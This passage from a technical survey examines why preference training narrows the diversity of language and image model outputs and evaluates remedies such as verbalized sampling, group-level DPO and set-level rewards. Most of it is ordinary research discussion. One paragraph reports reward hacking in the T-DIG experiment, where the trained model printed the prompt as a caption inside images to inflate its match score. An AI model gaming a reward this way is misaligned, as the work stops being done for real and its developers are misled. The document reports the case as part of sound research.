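The estimates of α also need rescaling before they are used in the formula for γ. The researchers estimated α using the average log-likelihood per token, but the derivation uses the log-likelihood of the whole response. For a 100-token response, that is 100 times as large, so an estimate of 0.57 corresponds to an α of 0.0057 in the formula. At β = 0.05, γ would then be about 1.1, a mild effect similar to sampling at a temperature of 0.9. Using 0.57 directly would give 12.4. With a much weaker penalty of β = 0.001, the corrected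 γ would be 6.7, so typicality bias could still have a large effect in some training runs.

The researchers also took 2,500 pairs from each of four preference datasets and checked how often five base models gave the preferred response a higher probability. The rates ranged from 51.6% to 61.7%, where guessing would give 50%. The lowest rate is within the margin of error of 50%, but most are clearly above it. This is weaker evidence than the HelpSteer analysis because it doesn't adjust for quality. Also, only two of the datasets consist purely of human judgements. Of the other two, one uses preferences from GPT-4 and one uses a mixture of sources.

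### Asking for several answers and their probabilities

The remedy, also called verbalized sampling, changes the prompt and requires no training. The user asks for five jokes about coffee, with the probability of each, instead of one joke. The idea is that a model that tends to repeat the same reply to the one-joke request will also tend to repeat the same reply to the five-joke request, but that reply will contain several jokes.

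The researchers tried this on poems, stories and jokes with models from several companies. They collected 30 outputs for each prompt and compared three kinds of request: one output at a time, a plain list of five, and a list of five with probabilities. They scored diversity from 0 to 100 by how much the outputs' embeddings differed.

| Task | One at a time | Plain list | List with probabilities |
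|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Verbalized sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as one request at a time. Quality scores from a language model were slightly lower, by 0.9 points out of 100 for poems, 2.8 for stories and 1.2 for jokes. Larger models gained about 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones.

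Asking for a plain list accounts for about two thirds of the improvement for poems, three fifths for stories and nine tenths for jokes. Results were more mixed when people rated how different two outputs were, on a scale from 1 to 4. For jokes, the average rose from 1.83 to 2.93 with a plain list and to 3.01 with probabilities. For stories, the plain list made almost no difference (2.74 to 2.76), but adding probabilities raised the average to 3.06. Each average covers only about 30 pairs of outputs.

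*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) asked models for every possible answer to simple questions and found no consistent benefit from also requesting probabilities. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, coverage was 92.8% with the study's own plain request and 77.6% with the original verbalized sampling prompt. A plain request in that prompt's format reached 76.3%, so most of the difference came from the format.

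The stated probabilities did appear useful when the researchers asked models to name a US state and compared the answers with how often each state appeared in about 900 million web documents. For GPT-4.1, the KL divergence from those frequencies fell from 0.54 with one request at a time to 0.44 with a plain list and 0.14 with stated probabilities. A plain list of all 50 states gives each one equal weight, so it can't reflect that people write about California more than Wyoming. This fits Jang and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o could describe a spread of survey opinion better than it could reproduce one through repeated calls.

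### Does the remedy identify the cause?

Verbalized sampling shows that a model that keeps telling the same joke can still produce others. *Verbalized Sampling* reports a diversity score of 22.5 for the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 base model. After DPO, the score was 5.3 with one request at a time but about 15 with the verbalized sampling prompt, so about two thirds of the base model's diversity was still available.

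This doesn't show that typicality bias caused the loss. The proof behind the method starts with a model that has already collapsed and doesn't depend on why it collapsed. It shows that a list with probabilities could match the starting model's distribution if the model states those probabilities accurately, but not that training leads it to do so. The remedy should work equally well on a model that narrowed because its fine-tuning examples were too similar or because the KL penalty was too weak. Each new item in a list also depends on the items before it, which discourages repetition whatever caused the loss of diversity.

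Typicality bias in preference data also can't explain diversity that disappears before developers use any preferences. Tulu 3 and both lines of Olmo 3 models described in the first section had already lost much of their diversity at supervised fine-tuning. People who write fine-tuning examples might favour familiar text too, but that would be a bias in the examples, not in the ratings. However, *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study in which fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it.

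A more direct test would be to train two language models on the same comparisons, correct the reward model's bias toward likely text for only one of them, and see whether that one keeps more of its variety. Zhang, Yu and colleagues leave reducing the bias in reward models to future work.

### Does training give model judges the same taste?

Developers often replace human raters with a language model that picks the better of two answers. If preference training makes a model favour familiar text, the model might also favour it when acting as a judge. Researchers who used this judge to measure progress would then reward the predictability that training had introduced.

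Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested this with two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. They used the model from each stage of training to write very short stories and to judge pairs of stories by the other family. They measured a story's predictability by its average surprise, the negative log-probability per token that a model assigns to the text.

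The writing did become more predictable. Under a base model from the other family, the trained models' stories had 7.0% to 9.2% lower surprisal per token for OLMo-2 and 24% to 25% lower for Zephyr. Almost all of this drop happened during supervised fine-tuning. DPO then made the stories more predictable to the family's own trained model, but not to the outside one.

The judges changed much less. Each one compared 200 pairs of stories, and the researchers estimated how its choices depended on predictability after adjusting for length. When the researchers asked which story was better, no trained judge's estimated preference for the more predictable story grew by as much as one percentage point. These estimates are imprecise because there were only ten writing prompts, and the data are compatible with growth of up to 2.7 points on a typical pair and about 5 points on the pairs that differed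 most. The OLMo-2 base model already preferred predictable stories by about 2.5 points, so the researchers can't rule out that training doubled this preference.

Nik Khah and Bahreini acknowledge another weakness in the design. The stories in each pair came from different stages of training, and models from later stages write more predictably. A judge that preferred the later model's story for its polish would look the same as one that preferred predictable text. When the researchers adjusted for the stage in a subset of longer stories, some estimates changed sign. They therefore claim only that they didn't detect the expected change.

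They then tried to create pairs that differed in predictability but not in quality. Asking Zephyr for a response with a probability below 10% made no clear difference to predictability, although *Verbalized Sampling* had used similar instructions to increase diversity in much larger models. Raising the temperature to 1.3 made the stories less predictable, but some stopped making sense. In one, a river had not existed for centuries and then turned out to have been erased from a map. When they chose stories that were naturally unpredictable, some of those also had broken logic. In blind readings of eight pairs, the two researchers preferred the more predictable story six times.

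These readings are too few to measure a human preference, but they illustrate the problem with the HelpSteer estimates. People may prefer predictable text because it is familiar or because a model's unpredictable text more often contains mistakes, and the ratings look the same either way.

The main experiment tested small models, so it does not directly test typicality bias in human raters. A model can also learn to write predictable text without learning to prefer it when judging. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that preference training always gives models a general preference for familiar text.

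Finished judges can still favour text they find likely. *Who Judges Matters* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) studied why judges favour models from their own family. Adjusting for how likely the judge found each text reduced the measured family effect by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. The paper warns that a common cause could make a text both easier to predict and more highly rated. It also cites an earlier finding by Wataoka and colleagues that judges give predictable text higher scores than people do.

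Training changed the judges in other ways. When Nik Khah and Bahreini asked which story was more creative, one trained Zephyr model chose a scrambled version of a story over the original 87% of the time. The other trained judges mostly picked whichever story came first. All of them passed the same check when asked which story was better. A poorly chosen question can therefore distort a model's ratings far more than any preference for predictable text that this study could detect.

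### When different models give the same answer

If many models move towards the same familiar answers, switching between them won't restore much variety. To test this, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 26,070 open-ended requests that real users had sent to a chatbot, 58% of which asked for creative content. They then had 25 models each write 50 responses to each of 100 sampled requests.

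In 79% of cases, a model's responses to the same prompt had an average embedding similarity above 0.8. Responses paired at random had a similarity between 0.1 and 0.2, but most of those pairs came from different prompts, so the comparison only gives a sense of the scale. Responses to the same prompt from two different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, the 25 models mostly wrote versions of "time is a river", while a smaller group of responses described time as a weaver. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page.

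When different models give similar responses, diversity loss is even harder to see in pairwise comparisons, because a voter who reads two versions of the river metaphor may call it a tie.

Typicality bias could lead different models to the same answers, but so could similar training data or training on each other's outputs. Jiang and colleagues did not test these explanations and left the cause open.

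### How well reward models and judges stand in for people

Jiang and colleagues also collected 31,250 human judgements, with 25 people judging each item. Of these, 18,750 were ratings of single responses on a scale from 1 to 5, and 12,500 were comparisons between two responses to the same prompt. Most preference datasets have far fewer judgements per item, too few to distinguish a response that everyone finds acceptable from one that some people love and others hate.

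The researchers compared the average human ratings with scores from six reward models, four model judges and 56 language models, using likelihood as the language models' score. The automatic scores matched the human ratings less well when responses were of similar quality or when raters disagreed. A reward model may therefore give clearly different scores to two responses that people like equally on average, and training can magnify such false gaps, as described earlier.

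The weaker match is probably partly statistical. Correlation tends to fall when a sample contains less variation, even if the automatic scores are just as accurate, and selecting responses with similar ratings removes variation. The smallest high-disagreement group of single responses also contained only 15 of the 750 items. The researchers got similar results when they chose the groups in other ways, but this may not remove the problem.

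An earlier, smaller study, *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024), reached a compatible result by sorting prompts instead of ratings. It asked three people to estimate how many of ten users would prefer each of two responses. A reward model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80 on 44 prompts with one correct answer, but at 0.57 on 106 prompts with several.

They attribute this partly to training data in which one person makes one choice between two responses. Such data record a narrow preference and a unanimous one in the same way. To address this, they had a language model make ten simulated choices for each pair, and trained the reward model to produce a larger score gap when those choices agreed. The correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.63 on prompts with several correct answers and barely changed on single-answer prompts. The improvement is modest, and the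 method relies on a language model to represent how real people would disagree.

### How averaging favours a compromise

Even perfectly accurate ratings lose information when researchers average them over people with different tastes. Suppose half of users love dry humour, the other half love slapstick, and a model can tell three jokes.

| Joke | Rating from dry-humour fans | Rating from slapstick fans | Average |
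|---|---|---|---|
| Dry joke | 5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Slapstick joke | 2 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Mild joke | 4 | 4 | 4.0 |

The mild joke has the highest average rating, although it is nobody's favourite. If the rewards equal these averages and the three jokes start out equally likely, the best distribution at β = 0.1 gives the mild joke 98.7% of the time. This is sensible when a user's taste is unknown and they will see only one joke, but it is a poor choice when users can ask again. If each user sees two jokes and only the higher rating counts, as in the earlier coin-toss example, picking each one at random from dry and slapstick gives an average of 4.25, while two mild jokes still score 4.

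Pairwise choices produce a different result from the same opinions. Users split evenly between the dry joke and the mild one, and the other pairs split the same way, so every comparison is a tie. The comparisons record which joke each person prefers but not by how much, so the mild joke loses its advantage. A slight preference for familiar text could then decide which joke survives training. If 60% of users preferred dry humour, the dry joke would win 60% of its comparisons with either of the others, and training would favour it over the joke that the other 40% love.

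Small groups of raters can also hide how divided people are. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) argues that when agreement is close to chance, a majority vote is a "fragile artifact" of the people who happened to take part, and that researchers should model the whole distribution of preferences. If users are evenly split between two jokes, three randomly chosen raters will all pick the same one a quarter of the time, and a dataset with only those three votes would show a unanimous preference that doesn't exist.

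## Does collecting preferences over groups of outputs restore the missing signal?

Collecting preferences over groups of outputs partly restores the signal missing from pointwise ratings, because someone comparing two groups can prefer the more varied one. But the main studies built or labelled their groups automatically, and their training formula scores a group by averaging over its members. A model trained this way can learn which answers it gives too often, but not that variety itself is good. Rewards calculated from a whole set of outputs avoid this limit, though so far software has decided what counts as varied.

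### From one output to a group

As described earlier, DPO scores an output y by β log(p(y)/p₀(y)). Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons*, replace this score with the average over a group. For a preferred group y₁, …, yₖ and a rejected group z₁, …, zₖ, training minimises

−log σ((β/k) Σ log(p(yᵢ)/p₀(yᵢ)) − (β/k) Σ log(p(zᵢ)/p₀(zᵢ))).

They call this method mDPO, and with k = 1 it is ordinary DPO. They also adapt IPO, a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the two scores instead of an ever larger one, and call the result mIPO.

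The derivation starts from a reward for the whole group, which could depend on how the members relate to each other. DPO's rearrangement turns that reward into the logarithm of the group's probability. A model draws its outputs independently, so the group's probability is the product of the members' probabilities, and its logarithm is a sum with no term for whether two members are alike. Wang and colleagues divide this sum by k so that larger groups don't get larger scores.

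### Integers, portraits and stories

Wang and colleagues first trained Llama 3 8B to pick random integers from a given range. They made about 3,000 pairs of groups, in which the preferred group came from a uniform distribution and the rejected group from an uneven one. On 100 test prompts, mIPO gave a more even spread than IPO 95% of the time, and mDPO beat DPO 80% of the time. These win rates don't show how large the differences were. All the methods included a term that trained the model to imitate the preferred numbers, because without it the model tended to answer outside the range.

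The second experiment used Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, and prompts for portraits of people in 50 occupations. For each training occupation, the preferred group had six images, one for each combination of two genders and three races. The rejected images came from the original model. The researchers kept ten occupations for testing and measured variety with the Simpson index, which is one minus the collision probability (here, the chance that two images fall in the same category).

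| Training | Gender (maximum 0.50) | Race (maximum 0.67) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.110 | 0.124 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the balanced images | 0.318 | 0.454 |
| DPO | 0.283 | 0.447 |
| mDPO, groups of six | 0.353 | 0.516 |

For gender, an index of 0.110 corresponds to a split of about 94 to 6, and 0.353 to about 77 to 23. The group method, mDPO, did best, but most of the improvement didn't depend on comparing groups. Imitating the balanced images accounted for about 85% of mDPO's gain on both measures. DPO, which compared single images, achieved 71% of mDPO's gain for gender and 82% for race.

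For stories, Wang and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B to write in five named genres and used the results as preferred groups. The rejected stories came from an older model, Llama 2 7B, which received the same prompts without a genre. GPT-4o identified the genre of each story generated after training. The table shows the KL divergence between the mix of genres and an even one, so lower is better.

| Method | One story per side | Groups of three | Groups of five |
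|---|---|---|---|
| DPO and mDPO | 0.170 | 0.126 | 0.142 |
| IPO and mIPO | 0.125 | 0.094 | 0.050 |

Comparing groups of stories helped with both methods, although groups of five did slightly worse than groups of three with mDPO. The preferred stories also came from a newer model, so the labels reflected quality as well as variety.

### The labels supply the information about variety

A group's score is an average, so it is linear in the same way as the average rating. A group that repeats the highest-scoring output therefore gets the highest possible score. Training can still increase variety, but only if some answers appear more often in preferred groups than in rejected ones.

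Suppose that in the ten-answer example, people always prefer a group containing all ten answers to a group that repeats one answer ten times. If the repeated answer is always answer 1, mDPO makes answer 1 less likely. The loss doesn't stop this at 10%, so a long enough training run would remove answer 1 altogether. Now suppose each of the ten answers is the repeated one equally often. Every answer then appears equally often in preferred and rejected groups, and the loss is lowest when the model keeps its starting distribution, even if that distribution gives one answer half the time. A score that averages over members therefore can't represent these people's consistent preference for variety.

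The portrait experiment resembles the case with answer 1, because the original model tended to portray the same kinds of people. *PopAlign* (Li, Singh and Grover, 2024), which presents a similar method for image generators, shows the role of the label even more clearly. It simplifies its group objective so that training handles one image at a time, and the only preference information used is whether that image came from a preferred or a rejected set. This still reduced a measure of gender imbalance from 0.417 to 0.184, where 0 would match the target distribution.

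Groups may work better than single outputs because they average out noise. Wang and colleagues tested this with ordinary instructions, where the aim was quality. They treated answers from a 70-billion-parameter model as preferred and those from an 8-billion-parameter model as rejected, even though the larger model doesn't always write the better answer. If the larger model's answer is better 60% of the time and quality follows a bell curve, the average of five of its answers would beat the average of five from the smaller model about 71% of the time, so the group label would be wrong less often.

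In this test, larger groups generally led to better models. But when GPT-4o judged which side was better, groups of two or three had no clear advantage over single answers. So larger groups improved quality mainly by compensating for unreliable labels. The same effect might explain part of the gains in diversity, but Wang and colleagues didn't repeat the comparison for diversity.

None of these experiments tested human preferences between groups. The researchers decided in advance that even numbers, balanced portraits and mixed genres were better, then built groups to match.

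### Rewards calculated from a whole set

Reinforcement learning can use a reward that depends on how outputs relate to each other, but ordinary GRPO doesn't. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) explains that the method scores each output separately and uses the group only to rescale those scores.

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, argue that single-output rewards leave only one kind of image. They divide a model's images for one prompt into modes, such as different compositions or styles. If wₖ is the share of mode k, r̄ₖ is its average reward and r̄ is the average over all images, the shares change according to

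dwₖ/dt = wₖ(r̄ₖ − r̄).

Modes with above-average rewards grow and the others shrink until only the best mode remains. This is a continuous version of the idealised update described earlier, so it also preserves exact ties and leaves out the KL penalty.

Their remedy gives each image a bonus based on the other images for the same prompt. Software called DreamSim measures how different each pair looks, and a clustering algorithm groups similar images. An image whose cluster contains n of the N images gets a bonus of √(N/n). Training multiplies this bonus by 0.7 and adds it to the image's quality score.

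If 12 of 16 images are in one cluster and 4 are in another, each image in the larger cluster gets a bonus of 1.15 before multiplication and each image in the smaller one gets 2, so the reward favors making more of the rarer kind. If the clusters have eight images each, every image gets 1.41 and neither kind has an advantage. In the ten-answer example, with a large sample and correct clustering, the average bonus would be 3.16 for model A and 1 for model B. Unlike the average rating or mDPO's group score, this reward changes with the spread of answers even when all ten are equally good.

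DiverseGRPO also keeps the model closer to its starting point during the early steps of generating an image, which largely determine the image's overall layout. The table compares the full method with ordinary GRPO. Variety is the average DreamSim difference, and quality is PickScore, an automatic score trained on human preferences.

| Image model and training reward | Variety, ordinary GRPO | Variety, DiverseGRPO | Quality, ordinary GRPO | Quality, DiverseGRPO |
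|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, PickScore | 0.128 | 0.152 | 0.881 | 0.884 |
| Flux.1, PickScore | 0.138 | 0.158 | 0.875 | 0.878 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, HPSv3 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.845 | 0.846 |

DiverseGRPO's outputs were 14% to 19% more varied than ordinary GRPO's at about the same quality. But the comparison favours DiverseGRPO in two ways. The researchers removed the KL penalty from ordinary GRPO because the penalty slowed improvements in quality, and they used DreamSim both to help set the reward and to measure the result. Other measures also improved, including FID, which compares the overall statistics of two collections of images. Here, though, FID measured how far a model had moved from its starting version, and only DiverseGRPO had a constraint to keep it close to that version.

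DreamSim's developers trained it on human judgements of which images look alike, so people have some influence on the reward, but those judgements don't show which sets of images people prefer. *Policy-based Tuning of Autoregressive Image Models with Instance- and Distribution-Level Rewards* (2026) uses real images as the standard instead, rewarding each generated image by how much including it brings the model's overall output closer to the real collection, as measured by FID.

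### The missing experiment with human choices

No work published in 2026 seems to train on people's choices between sets, although such a study may exist. The closest is *T-DIG* (Khanuja, Gandikota and colleagues, 2026), which trains a language model to turn a user's request into several prompts for an image generator, so that the images vary in whatever way the user asks. In each attempt, the model writes four prompts, and the reward scores the resulting images together. As in DiverseGRPO, software trained on human judgements of similarity measures the variety, but T-DIG's software can focus on a named feature such as lighting or pose.

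The experiment also shows how models can exploit a set-level reward. When the researchers rewarded variety alone, the diversity score rose from 0.333 to 0.617, but the match score, which measures how well images fit the original prompt, fell from 0.865 to 0.228. Adding a penalty for poor matches restored the match score but produced prompts averaging 123 words. After a further penalty for length, the model sometimes had the original prompt printed inside the image as a caption, which inflated the match score. With a third penalty, based on predicted human preferences, the diversity score was 0.454 and the match score was 0.849.

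In this study, people compared sets only to evaluate the finished system. They judged its sets more varied in the requested way than those of each competing method in 64% to 96% of cases. Albuquerque and colleagues also used comparisons between sets only for evaluation.

Existing preference data can't easily supply the missing signal. Before collecting ratings, Jiang and colleagues sorted each prompt's responses into clusters and kept one response per cluster. This gave raters a wide range of answers to score, but removed the repetition that a judgement of the whole set would need to detect.

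A direct test would be to train a reward model on human choices between sets of outputs, so that it scores whole sets, and then use it in reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues describe this version before simplifying it. Such a reward model could learn to score a set of ten different answers above a set of ten copies of one answer, whichever answer is copied. Developers could then score each output by how much the set's score changes when they remove that output.

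### Cost and set size

Li and colleagues considered having people build balanced sets by replacing one image at a time until the set looked fair, but decided that finding qualified annotators for a large collection would be too expensive. Choosing between two finished sets is cheaper. All the judgements in Albuquerque and colleagues' study total about 219 hours, which would cost roughly $3,300 at the $15 an hour that Jiang and colleagues paid.

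Text takes longer to judge. In *A Universal Avoidance Method for Diverse Multi-branch Generation* (2026), students earned $0.50 per example for answering four questions about sets of five outputs from several methods. At that rate, one judgement for each of the roughly 33,000 prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model would cost about $16,500. Experts, longer texts or several raters per pair would cost more, but the amount is small for a large AI company.

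Sets also have to be small enough for people to judge reliably. In *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025), people compared only three outputs per method, and the researchers favoured prompts with short responses because raters struggled to remember long ones. Preference data collected this way would be of little use for detecting whether a model reuses the same plot in full-length stories.

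A narrow model may also produce sets that are too alike for people to prefer one for its variety. Li and colleagues found that only 6 of 100 images for the prompt "doctor" showed women. Two sets of five images from that model would both show only men about 54% of the time, and only 3% of sets would include at least two men and two women. For "engineer", none of the 100 images showed a woman. This is why Li and colleagues added identities to the prompts to make their preferred sets. Human raters might need sets made the same way, and then whoever writes the prompts would decide what kinds of variety raters can choose.

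### Whose idea of variety counts

Wang and colleagues' portraits cover three races and two genders, while Li and colleagues use six racial or ethnic categories. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier leaves out non-binary people and many ethnic groups, and that appearance doesn't determine a person's identity. They also avoided prompts such as "the president of the United States", where people might disagree about whether a varied set would be fairer or would misrepresent the facts.

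Stories raise the same problem. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos reward an even spread over nine genres, three styles and three tones. The language model that assigns these labels agrees with people about 90% of the time, nearly as often as people agree with each other. But this agreement is about which label fits a story, so it isn't evidence that readers want equal numbers of humorous, sombre and neutral stories from every prompt.

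Asking people to choose between sets still requires deciding what kind of variety matters, because the question has to specify it. Li and colleagues asked which set was more diverse in identity, but their instructions also mentioned colour and subject matter, so two people could follow them and choose different sets.

Users want different kinds of variety. When Khanuja and colleagues showed people pictures of a group at a table with laptops and books, one person asked for different laptops and camera angles, another for people doing different things, and a third for people of different ethnicities. Averaging their preferences would favour some of these requests over others, much as averaging ratings of jokes can favour a joke that is nobody's favourite. Letting each user name the kind of variety they want avoids this problem, but only for users who notice that the first set is too narrow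 and ask for another.
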